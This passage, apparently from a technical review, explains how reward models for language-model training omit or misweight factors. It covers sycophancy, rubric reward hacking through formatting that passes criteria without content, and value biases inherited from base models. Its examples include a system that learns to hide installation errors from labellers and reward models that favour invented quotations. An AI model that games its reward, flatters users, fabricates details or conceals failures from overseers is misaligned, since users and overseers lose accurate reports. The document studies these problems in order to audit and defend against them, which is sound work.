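Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as with thumbs ratings, since people tend to favour answers that match their own mistakes. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on their own conversations, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results fit the conjecture, but they cover only one subset of the data, and the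 datasets differ in many other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small language model against an automated judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had another model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, against 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite values. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to emphasise the value did so more often. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways, so the risk depends on how particular instructions define a value.

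Sycophancy can increase without further training. When the same researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 finished models, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some of the sycophancy users noticed in April 2025 may therefore have come from the model's input rather than its reward.

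### A written rubric that stopped measuring quality

In rubric-based training, a language model judges each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Together, the judge and rubric serve as a reward model. Anyone can read a rubric and add missing criteria, so it might seem safer than a learned score.

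In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters this way, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each and on science questions with about 27. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions it had not been trained on, which had their own rubrics. The medical test used 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o mini, which also supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers. Sonnet 4.6 is the stronger model and costs about 20 times as much.

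In the largest model's medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72 per cent. On the training questions, the reward reached about 98 per cent. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak of 67.5 per cent.

Yang and colleagues call it overclaiming when the training judge accepts a criterion that the stronger judge rejects. At step 600 of the medical run, this happened on 41.5 per cent of the criteria that earn points, and the reverse happened on only 2.5 per cent. By then the answers relied heavily on repeated headings and placeholder lists. A tidy bulleted summary can pass a criterion like "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever it contains, and training will reinforce it each time. Although the rubrics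 asked for content, the training judge gave credit without it, so form was the stand-in feature and content was the omitted factor.

Both judges use the same rubric, so comparing their scores reveals lenient grading but not a criterion missing from the rubric. The stronger judge can also be wrong. Constant excess harshness would not make its score rise and then fall, but its errors might grow as the answers became stranger. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the decline.

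The proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, hides a random part of each rubric whenever the training reward is computed. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and the next step uses a new random selection. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well on almost any selection. The table gives the largest model's averages over steps 400 to 600.

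| Share of criteria hidden | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: overclaimed | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were hidden, compared with 21.5 when none were hidden. In medicine, hiding about 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes an answer good.

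The medical gains are small enough to be noise. Yang and colleagues ran almost every configuration once, but they ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria hidden. The first run averaged 26.2 per cent and the repeat 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the model trained on the full rubric. The science gains for the largest model deserve more confidence because they are more than twice the difference between those two runs and came with a clear fall in overclaiming.

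### What pretraining supplies

Christian, Thompson and colleagues found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that when preference data don't determine a feature's weight, much of that weight comes from the language model on which developers build the reward model.

A reward model will score any response, even a single word, so researchers ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and rank the possible one-word answers by score. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had scored every token (a word or fragment of one) in the vocabularies of ten leading reward models. One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

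Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, friends, family). They gave the ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the median rank of each group of words. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were of medium size, and even the Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked words.

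The same split appears in the probabilities that the underlying Gemma and Llama models assign to these words before any reward training. This suggests that the reward models inherited the split but doesn't establish it, because the ten reward models came from various developers and were trained on various datasets. So the researchers trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical preference pairs and training settings.

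With 77,000 pairs, the difference was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In a second dataset, increasing the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs reduced the difference, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate it. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data. Another group's Gemma and Llama reward models also still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

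Ordinary preference data presumably contain few comparisons that bear on whether freedom matters more than love, so each model largely keeps its initial ranking of the two. Larger datasets contain more indirect evidence, and the models' rankings become more similar. Christian and colleagues did not ask people to rank the words, so the experiments show that the data were not enough to settle the question, but not which model, if either, is wrong.

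### How far each case supports a causal claim

| Case | What differed between the versions compared | What was measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Several reward signals, memory and data together | Behaviour in a product with 500 million weekly users | Which change was responsible |
| Rubric Dropout | The criteria that counted at each training step | A second AI judge's scores on unfamiliar questions | Whether human experts would agree, and whether the runs repeat |
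| Inherited values | The base model | Rankings of single words | Whether a policy trained on these scores would behave differently |

Changing only the base model comes close to a controlled experiment, so it gives the strongest evidence about causes. Its consequences for users are uncertain, because one-word answers are very different from the advice people get from a chatbot. The GPT-4o update affected a very large number of users, but several explanations fit it equally well. Shapira and colleagues make one of them more credible by showing that optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement when a reward model has one, though their work cannot show that OpenAI's reward had that preference.

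Only OpenAI could settle that, by retraining the April version with one change removed at a time. Testing each change separately would not be enough, because each had looked beneficial when OpenAI did so.

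## Checking what the preference data could not teach

Checking the preference data can identify factors that no reward model, however large, could have learned from them. This costs less than retraining a released model with one change removed, and a developer can do it before training anything, rather than after users have encountered the fault. An outside auditor who has the preference pairs but not the model can also do it.

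### Counting the pairs that differ

The check starts with a list of factors that matter in the intended setting. For the health assistant, a clinician might list the fit between confidence and evidence, warnings about drug interactions, and advice to see a doctor when a symptom warrants it. A language model can suggest more. *FaST* (2025), which deals with learning preferences from very few labels, describes putting a whole questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, with the possible responses, into GPT-4o's prompt and asking for the features that distinguish the responses. The prompt contains no labels, so the list describes how the responses differ, not which ones people liked. But a list drawn from the data can contain only features that vary there, and this check is meant to find the ones that don't. Someone who knows the intended setting therefore has to write the main list without looking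 at the pairs.

For each factor, the developer then counts the pairs whose responses differ in it. Counting the responses that contain the factor isn't enough, because a factor that appears in both responses of a pair, such as a warning, cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

Take a dataset of 50,000 pairs in which exactly one response warns about drug interactions in 0.1 per cent of pairs. That leaves 50 pairs from which to learn whether people want the warning. If n pairs differ in a factor and labellers choose the response that has it in a share p of them, the usual test statistic is

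z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

The denominator is how far the share would typically stray from one half if labellers were tossing coins, about 7 percentage points when n is 50. If labellers truly prefer the warning 60 per cent of the time, it wins about 30 of the 50 comparisons and z is about 1.4. Coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this result can't be told from chance. If labellers prefer the warning 80 per cent of the time, it wins about 40 comparisons and z is about 4.2. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets.

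A developer needs about 190 relevant pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60 per cent preference. If only 0.1 per cent of collected pairs test the feature, the developer would have to collect about 190,000 pairs to get that many, or could write 190 pairs for the purpose.

A high z shows that the labels carry a signal, but the reward model may not have learned it from 50 pairs among 50,000. The answers in those pairs may also differ in another way, such as length. If the answer with the warning is longer in 45 of the 50 pairs, only the other 5 can separate a preference for warnings from a preference for length. Repeating the count on only the pairs where the factor and its most likely confound favor different answers would help tell the two apart.

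50,000 pairs are too many to read by hand, so in practice a language model tags them, and its mistakes matter most for rare factors. If it wrongly reports a difference in 1 per cent of pairs, it flags about 500 pairs in addition to the 50 real ones. An 80 per cent preference among the real ones then looks like 53 per cent overall, with a z of about 1.3. A person can correct this by reading the 550 flagged pairs, which is tedious but feasible.

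### Finding the differences without a list

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract the differences from the response pairs themselves. They first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes to represent the text's meaning. They then subtract one response's embedding from the other's, which removes much of what the two have in common.

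They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a code in which most entries are zero. Their code has 32 entries, and about four are nonzero for any one pair. Because the network can use so few entries at a time, each tends to stand for one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. The entry's sign shows which response has more of that feature.

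The entries have no names yet. To name one, a language model reads five pairs in which the entry is large and describes the difference in a phrase. Another model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the phrase only if that model's judgments correlate with the entry's values. The researchers then use the labels for the first time, in a regression that predicts the label from each feature while holding the difference in length constant. The regression estimates how much a response's chance of winning changes when it has more of the feature.

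Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs the dataset's measurable preferences, and those that predict the labels its expressed preferences. The distinction matters for an audit because a factor that varies widely but has no effect on the labels is evidence that these labellers, on average, did not care about it, rather than a gap in the data. A reward model might give no weight to either this factor or one that never varied, but new pairs from the same labellers would probably help only with the second.

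The method was applied to seven datasets. Among them, PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, the Reddit data use upvotes as labels, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on harmful requests, and Tulu 3 is a mixture that developers use to train open models.

| Dataset | Named features | Features that predict the label | One feature and its effect on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
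| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | Refuses the request: −31 points |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Emphasises sustainability: −34 points |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Expresses uncertainty or deflects: −14 points |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics: −14 points |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Gives a definitive answer: +8 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Fulfils a harmful request: −34 points |
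| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines: +10 points |

What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its makers generated the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its responses differ in content, such as whether they bring up social justice or favour traditional choices. Developers can compare responses this way before they pay for any labels, when the comparison is most useful.

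The HH-RLHF result is a concern for the health assistant. The responses differ in expressed uncertainty in 23 per cent of pairs, so coverage looks excellent, and labellers mostly chose the response without it. But the feature covers both honest doubt and evasion. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn to penalise any uncertainty when the labellers only wanted an answer. The count for "expresses uncertainty" would pass even if the count for "expresses uncertainty where the evidence is weak" were close to zero.

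In Community Alignment, the rejection of responses that mention sustainability has a similar explanation. These responses brought up the topic when someone had asked for an outfit for a formal event or help with building a website, and annotators disliked the irrelevance. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely cause, since three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalize the topic itself, and would then mark down a good answer about home insulation.

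These are correlations in the data, and a trained model need not follow them. In one case, the researchers showed that a feature they had found in the data alone did shape the reward model. They trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena, and it scored 8.9 per cent on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed labellers rejecting a refusal. A model trained on the altered data scored 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss elsewhere.

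The method is much weaker on the factors that matter most for the health assistant. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The code also has room only for common differences. The rarest named feature across the seven datasets appears in about 1 per cent of pairs, ten times as often as the drug warnings in the example above. Enlarging the code from 32 entries to 128 raised the number of distinct features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, so a factor's absence from the shorter list is poor evidence that the data lacks it. The automatic list is useful for finding factors nobody thought to look for, but the count is still necessary for any factor the clinician has named.

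### Labels that depend on something hidden

The preference a dataset expresses is an average, which can hide disagreement among annotators. Community Alignment, which records who labelled each pair, strongly favours lists overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of its annotators prefer paragraphs. If a reward model isn't given the annotator's identity, that identity is hidden context, and the model has to predict one preference for all annotators.

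*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on preferences in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda count, which is also the name of a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another response, across all responses in the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

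With two responses, Borda count is majority rule. Suppose 70 per cent of labellers prefer A, a short answer about a supplement, to B, which adds a paragraph on drug interactions. Training gives A a score 0.85 higher than B's, since σ(0.85) is about 0.7. If only 30 per cent of the assistant's later users prefer A, the reward model still scores A higher. Its accuracy is then 30 per cent among users, although it had the best possible accuracy on held-out labels, 70 per cent.

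More labels from the same people make the incorrect figure of 70 per cent look more certain. Its standard error is 4.6 points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000.

A difference in medication could explain why most labellers prefer A but most users do not. Suppose 90 per cent of people who take no prescription drugs prefer A, but only 10 per cent of those who take them do. If three-quarters of labellers take none, A wins 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70 per cent of the time. If three-quarters of users take them, A wins 30 per cent of the time. A developer who recorded each labeller's medication could reweight the labels or add medication to the reward model's input. Without that record, the 30 per cent of labels against A look like noise.

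With more than two responses, how the reward model ranks any two can depend on which others are in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its average is 0.7. The reward model scores B above A, although most labellers prefer A. Without C in the data, it would have scored A higher. An auditor who finds a surprising ranking should therefore ask which responses the developer sampled as well as who labelled them.

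Borda count also takes no account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent lose 1 unit of benefit from the distraction and 20 per cent gain 50 from learning about the grant, the average benefit is 9.2 units, but training still favours leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary training does recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response.

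Their proposed detector, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range. In the simplest version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and training maximises

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where A is the response that the labeller chose and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If labellers keep disagreeing about a certain kind of response, the model fits them best by giving that kind a large s. For a whole dataset, r² is the variance of the means divided by that variance plus the average of s². A low r² indicates that much of the variation in people's judgements comes from something outside the input.

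In a synthetic test, the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued numbers below 0.8 at face value, while a hidden coin toss made those above 0.8 worth either double or nothing. Each number's average value was still the number itself, so 0.9 should rank above 0.7. But 0.9 has a Borda count of only 0.5, against 0.8 for 0.7, and ordinary training closely followed the Borda count. The distributional model gave a large spread for numbers above 0.8, where the coin toss affected the value.

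The more realistic test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the labels favour the more helpful response and half favour the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction each labeller was following.

| Training labels | r², mean and spread | r², categorical version | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (ordinary model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% |
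| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% |

One version of the model fits a bell curve to the scores, while the categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score levels. In both versions, r² fell when the researchers mixed the two kinds of label without indicating which half each pair came from. Scoring responses by the bottom percentile of the range instead of its centre cut the rate at which the categorical model preferred harmful answers to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get such answers out of a chatbot) from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent.

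There is no threshold below which r² is bad, since the table gives 0.53 for both a clean dataset and a mixed one. An auditor can compare subsets, such as crowd workers and clinicians, using the same version of the method, and should then read the responses with the widest spread. Careless labelling also widens the spread, so a person has to judge whether the disagreement has a pattern.

The detector depends on disagreement among the labellers. If none of the labellers in the supplement example took prescription drugs, 90 per cent of them would choose A and little would seem wrong.

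*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, handles context that a developer has recorded by using several interpretable sets of weights and a component that chooses among them based on the recorded characteristics. According to the paper, the alternative is to average many cultures into a single rule that none of them may hold.

### Labels that no available reward explains

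Robotics has a more direct test for a missing feature. A robot that learns from people usually infers which of its candidate rewards best explains what a person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by Bobu and colleagues, proposes also checking whether any of them explains it well.

Suppose a robot's reward can depend only on the length of its path and its height above the table, and a person keeps pushing the arm away from a laptop. No weighting of these two features explains the pushes any better than it would explain random shoves. A standard learner would choose the best-fitting weighting anyway and might infer that the person likes long paths. Bobu and colleagues' method estimates how well the best weighting explains the correction, and the worse the fit, the less the correction changes the reward.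 They tested it on a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

Poor fit can also come from a person's clumsiness, so it is a reason to look more closely but doesn't identify the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), the robot asks the person to teach it the feature. The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to well clear of it, and a network learns the feature from those paths. Merker and colleagues instead look for neglected features among candidates they assume the robot already has, so their method would miss the laptop if nobody had included it.

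A text reward model has no short list of features, and a large network can fit almost any set of training labels, but two comparisons come close to the same test. The simpler one measures how often two people agree when they label the same pairs independently. If labellers vary at random around a shared tendency for each pair, a perfect predictor would match a label at least as often as two labellers match each other. So if labellers agree on 80 per cent of pairs and the reward model's held-out accuracy is 70 per cent, the model is at least 10 points less accurate than a perfect predictor would be. Held-out accuracy alone would not reveal this gap, which may exist because the labellers all saw a side panel that the model's input lacks, or because the dataset is too small.

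The other comparison uses Movva and colleagues' named features as the candidate list. A prediction from those features achieves 93 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but 30 per cent on HH-RLHF. The list therefore omits most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF, and an auditor who had read all 24 features would still not know what mainly drives the labels.

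### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Agreement between labellers does not help when they all lack the same information. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system that installs software while the labeller sees only a log file. After installing some drivers, the system tries to install another package, CUDA, and can suppress the command's error messages.

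Suppose that, compared with stopping after the drivers, a logged failure lowers true reward by 5 units, and a hidden failure lowers it by 6 because nobody will notice it and fix it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller can't tell whether the system never tried or tried and hid the failure. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 20 per cent, they expect a loss of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, far less than the 5 for a failure they can see. Training on their choices therefore rewards suppressing the errors, unless they put the chance of a hidden failure above five-sixths.

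A system may also do the opposite and produce long logs that the user doesn't want, because they show the labeller that the work succeeded. Lang and colleagues prove that, if what the labeller sees is fully determined by what happened, any loss from training on the labeller's choices involves making the work look better than it is, displaying good work in ways that leave the user worse off, or both. A health assistant could do either, by leaving out a trial that found no effect or by padding an answer with citations that reassure the reader but add nothing.

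More labels of the same kind cannot repair this, because they measure the labeller's expectation and not the outcome. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 5 units whether or not the system suppressed error messages, that both cases leave the same log, and that the labeller thinks suppression has a 20 per cent chance. Their choices reveal only the average:

0.8 × (value of ordinary success) + 0.2 × (value of success with errors suppressed) = 5

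Values of 5 and 5 satisfy the equation, but so do 0 and 25. A reward model with the second pair predicts every choice correctly, so even infinitely many comparisons would not rule it out, and it gives a policy a strong incentive to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues' theorem shows that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those changes to the reward that leave the labeller's expectation the same for everything they might see.

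Knowing what the labellers believed can reduce the ambiguity. It removes all of it in Lang and colleagues' example of unwanted logs, but some remains in the CUDA example. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the idea more practical by describing beliefs in terms of features. It cites an early experiment in which evaluators praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can reward grasping instead of hovering. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that labellers believed they saw linearly span all the combinations that can occur. This result is theoretical, and the proposal to use a language model to describe people's beliefs is still preliminary.

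For the health assistant, a cheaper remedy is to give clinicians a few hundred pairs that crowd workers have already labelled, along with the trials the answers refer to, and have them label the pairs again. If the clinicians reverse many of the labels, the crowd workers were judging something other than accuracy. Asking labellers to write down what they think each answer got right would also help, because it shows what they took for granted.

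Preferences that a developer infers from behaviour have a related weakness. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, mistakes about which options a person had considered usually did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every category of mistake. The worst category occasionally led to very large losses, because the robot learned nearly the reverse of what the person wanted. When a labeller sees two answers side by side, the developer knows which options they considered, at least if they read both to the end. But someone who clicks on a thumbs-up icon has seen only one answer, and the developer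 can only guess what they compared it with.

### Factors that nobody lists

All of this relies on someone naming the right factors or on the pairs containing them. Designers systematically leave things out because they write down requirements for the system they imagine. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a supervisor who wants a machine to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has confused the two. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the real machine to the unsafe state, so asking them more carefully for their "true" reward would not help. Designers may also leave out outcomes they believe are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

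Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm uses the reward to infer what the designer probably expected. States that every optimal plan would pass through if the designer's beliefs were correct may be goals, and states that no optimal plan would visit may be forbidden. If the real machine can't meet all of these expectations at once, the algorithm asks the designer about the ones that conflict. On grids of 9 to 144 squares, it needed between 1 and 15 questions on average, and the plans it accepted violated none of the designer's expectations. A simplified version of an earlier method, which asks no questions, violated between about 1 and 6 on average. The algorithm has to know the designer's mistaken beliefs in advance, which is a strong assumption outside a grid.

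Beside the list of factors, the developer can write a list of things the system supposedly cannot do, and have an engineer check it against the current version. Suppose the health assistant's designers expected it only to answer questions, and a later update lets it order supplements. Whether it asks before spending the user's money now matters a great deal. Nobody listed that factor, because the assistant could not place orders when the list was written, and none of the preference pairs contains an order. The count would therefore leave the factor out, the autoencoder would have no difference to encode, and the labellers could not have disagreed about it. A search of the trained model might still find some sensitivity to orders that it acquired in pretraining.

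## Searching for features the reward model misjudges or ignores

Preference data show only what a reward model could have learned, so an auditor has to test the finished model by giving it responses to score and seeing what changes the score. Most of the methods below don't require access to the model's weights, so outside auditors can use them too.

The quickest approach is to tag many responses for features and see which tags go with high scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo tag the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then regressed an open reward model's scores on the tags. With the other tagged features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than non-eloquent text. But the regression controls only for tagged features, so omitted-variable bias can distort these estimates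 too.

### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair avoids this problem because its two responses differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) make such pairs by taking a response written by one language model and asking another to add a feature, such as triple spaces between words, with the smallest possible edit. The second model must keep the length, style and tone the same and leave any existing mistakes uncorrected.

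For a feature A, they then compute two averages over many prompts:

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the response with A, counting a tie as half

For a feature A, R(A) is the bias strength and J(A) is the judge win rate. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of people because human judgements are expensive. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favours it but the judge doesn't.

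In one of their pairs, the question is whether a newspaper corrected a poll only on its website. The original answer declines to discuss specific articles. The rewrite adds a quotation from the newspaper's editor-in-chief, an invented Jane Doe, who calls the claim false. A reward model that scores the rewrite higher is rewarding a made-up quotation.

Rewriters also make changes they weren't asked to make. Wang and colleagues use three rewriters, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because an effect that appears with several of them probably comes from the feature itself. To save money, they mostly use the original response as the version without the feature, so only one side of each pair has been rewritten. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that imperfect rewrites can bias the estimate substantially, and corrects for this by rewriting twice. In effect, the auditor has the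 rewriter add the feature and then remove it, and compares the two rewritten versions. Suppose that a rewriter adding a drug warning to a health answer also tidies the grammar, and that the reward model ignores the warning but gives 0.4 points for the tidier grammar. Comparing the original with the rewrite would wrongly attribute the 0.4 points to the warning. Comparing the two rewrites would give a difference close to zero, because both have the tidier grammar.

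### The search loop

Measuring R(A) and J(A) requires choosing a feature first, but the aim here is to find features nobody has listed. Wang and colleagues start with 20 topics, from Python debugging to medical advice, and have language models write user prompts for each. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.

For each prompt, a language model reads several answers with their scores and proposes features that distinguish high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores before showing them to the model, then ask what the answers that appear to score low have in common. This steers the model towards features that sound like faults but go with high scores. They don't mention reward models, because the model might then just list biases it had read about. After merging duplicates, they keep 64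 candidate features per topic.

The search then runs for five rounds. Each round measures R(A) on a small batch of prompts and drops candidates with low R(A), then measures J(A) and drops candidates the judge favors. It keeps the 16 that best combine high R(A) with low J(A), or 10 in the last round. Between rounds, a language model writes four variations on each remaining candidate, so the search tries about 320 candidates per topic. In a comparison with the same number of candidates, five rounds found more and stronger biases than a single large batch, though the researchers ran each version only once.

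With 320 candidates and batches of 16 or 32 prompts, some features would look like biases by chance. The finalists therefore went through a second test on new prompts with all three rewriters. Each had to show R(A) above 0 and J(A) below 0.5 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of features tested. The researchers then removed by hand any duplicates and any features they didn't consider undesirable. That left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

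The final test, again on unseen prompts, checks whether the effect appears with at least two of the three rewriters. A candidate passes if, for both the reward model and the judge, the second-smallest of the three p-values is below 0.01 after being doubled and multiplied by 17, the number of candidates. The original p-value must therefore be under about 0.0003. Ten of the 17 candidates passed.

### What the search found

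The reward model under test was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Its strangest preference was for triple spaces between words, which the search found by accident. One sampled answer about politics contained a typo, so "contains minor spelling errors" became a candidate feature. The reward model penalized spelling errors (R was −0.40) and penalized doubled words more (−0.76). The search then tried extra spacing (+0.91) and triple spacing (+0.41, with a judge win rate of 0.03). These figures come from small training batches. When the researchers tested triple spacing on every topic, with 240 pairs each, the preference appeared in most but not all conversational topics.

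Invented detail is more worrying. On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search returned the feature "includes a brief quotation attributed to a named official". Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of a broader feature, so they wrote and tested their own description, which covered specific but false details that are not obviously wrong. Its bias strength was 2.52 and its judge win rate was 0.156. A feature's description can therefore be too narrow even when the effect is real, and someone has to read the pairs to notice.

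The model's formatting preferences also depend on the topic of the prompt. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the model favoured only bold text out of the seven formatting features tested. On 64 how-to prompts, it also strongly favoured lists. An auditor who tested only the broad mixture would have concluded that lists don't affect the score.

Medical advice was one of the 13 topics that produced no candidates, but this is weak reassurance for the company with the health assistant. Wang and colleagues tested the first step of the search by planting known biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus, but it did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature. They ran only ten trials per setting. If none of the six open models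 ever warns about drug interactions, nothing in their answers would lead the language model to propose such warnings as a feature. The search could then find that feature only through a lucky variation, which is how it found triple spacing.

Conversely, a real bias may never matter, because the policy may never write the kind of text it affects, such as text with triple spaces. Sampling answers from the policy that the company will train would make the list of biases more relevant, though it wouldn't cover whatever the policy learns to write later.

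### Wrongly rewarded and ignored features

The search looks for features that the reward model wrongly rewards, often stand-ins such as an assured tone. If the reward model instead omits a feature A, J(A) is far from 0.5 because the feature affects the judge's preference, but R(A) is close to 0 because it barely affects the reward model's score.

| | Judge prefers the response without the feature: J(A) well below 0.5 | Judge prefers the response with the feature: J(A) well above 0.5 |
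|---|---|---|
| **Score rises: R(A) clearly above 0** | Wrongly rewarded, e.g. certainty about a weak trial. The search keeps these. | Rightly rewarded, e.g. answering the question asked |
| **Score barely moves: R(A) near 0** | Ignored fault, e.g. citing a trial that doesn't exist | Ignored merit, e.g. warning about a drug interaction |

If R(A) is clearly negative, the auditor can replace the feature with its opposite ("lacks a warning") and use the same table. If J(A) is near 0.5, the feature either doesn't matter or matters in a way the judge can't detect.

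The search drops a good feature that the reward model ignores early on, because each round removes candidates that the judge likes. A bad feature that the reward model ignores can last longer, because a low J(A) makes a candidate more likely to be kept. The search even generated further variations of spelling errors and doubled words, although the reward model penalised both. But an ignored bad feature can't pass the later tests, which require R(A) to be clearly above 0.

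The search therefore measures some omitted factors and then discards the measurements. An auditor could save R(A) and J(A) for every candidate and check the bottom row of the table as well as the top left cell. The judge would have to score more candidates, because the search currently drops some before they reach it. This use of the method is an inference from its definitions, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

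### Testing the health assistant for an ignored factor

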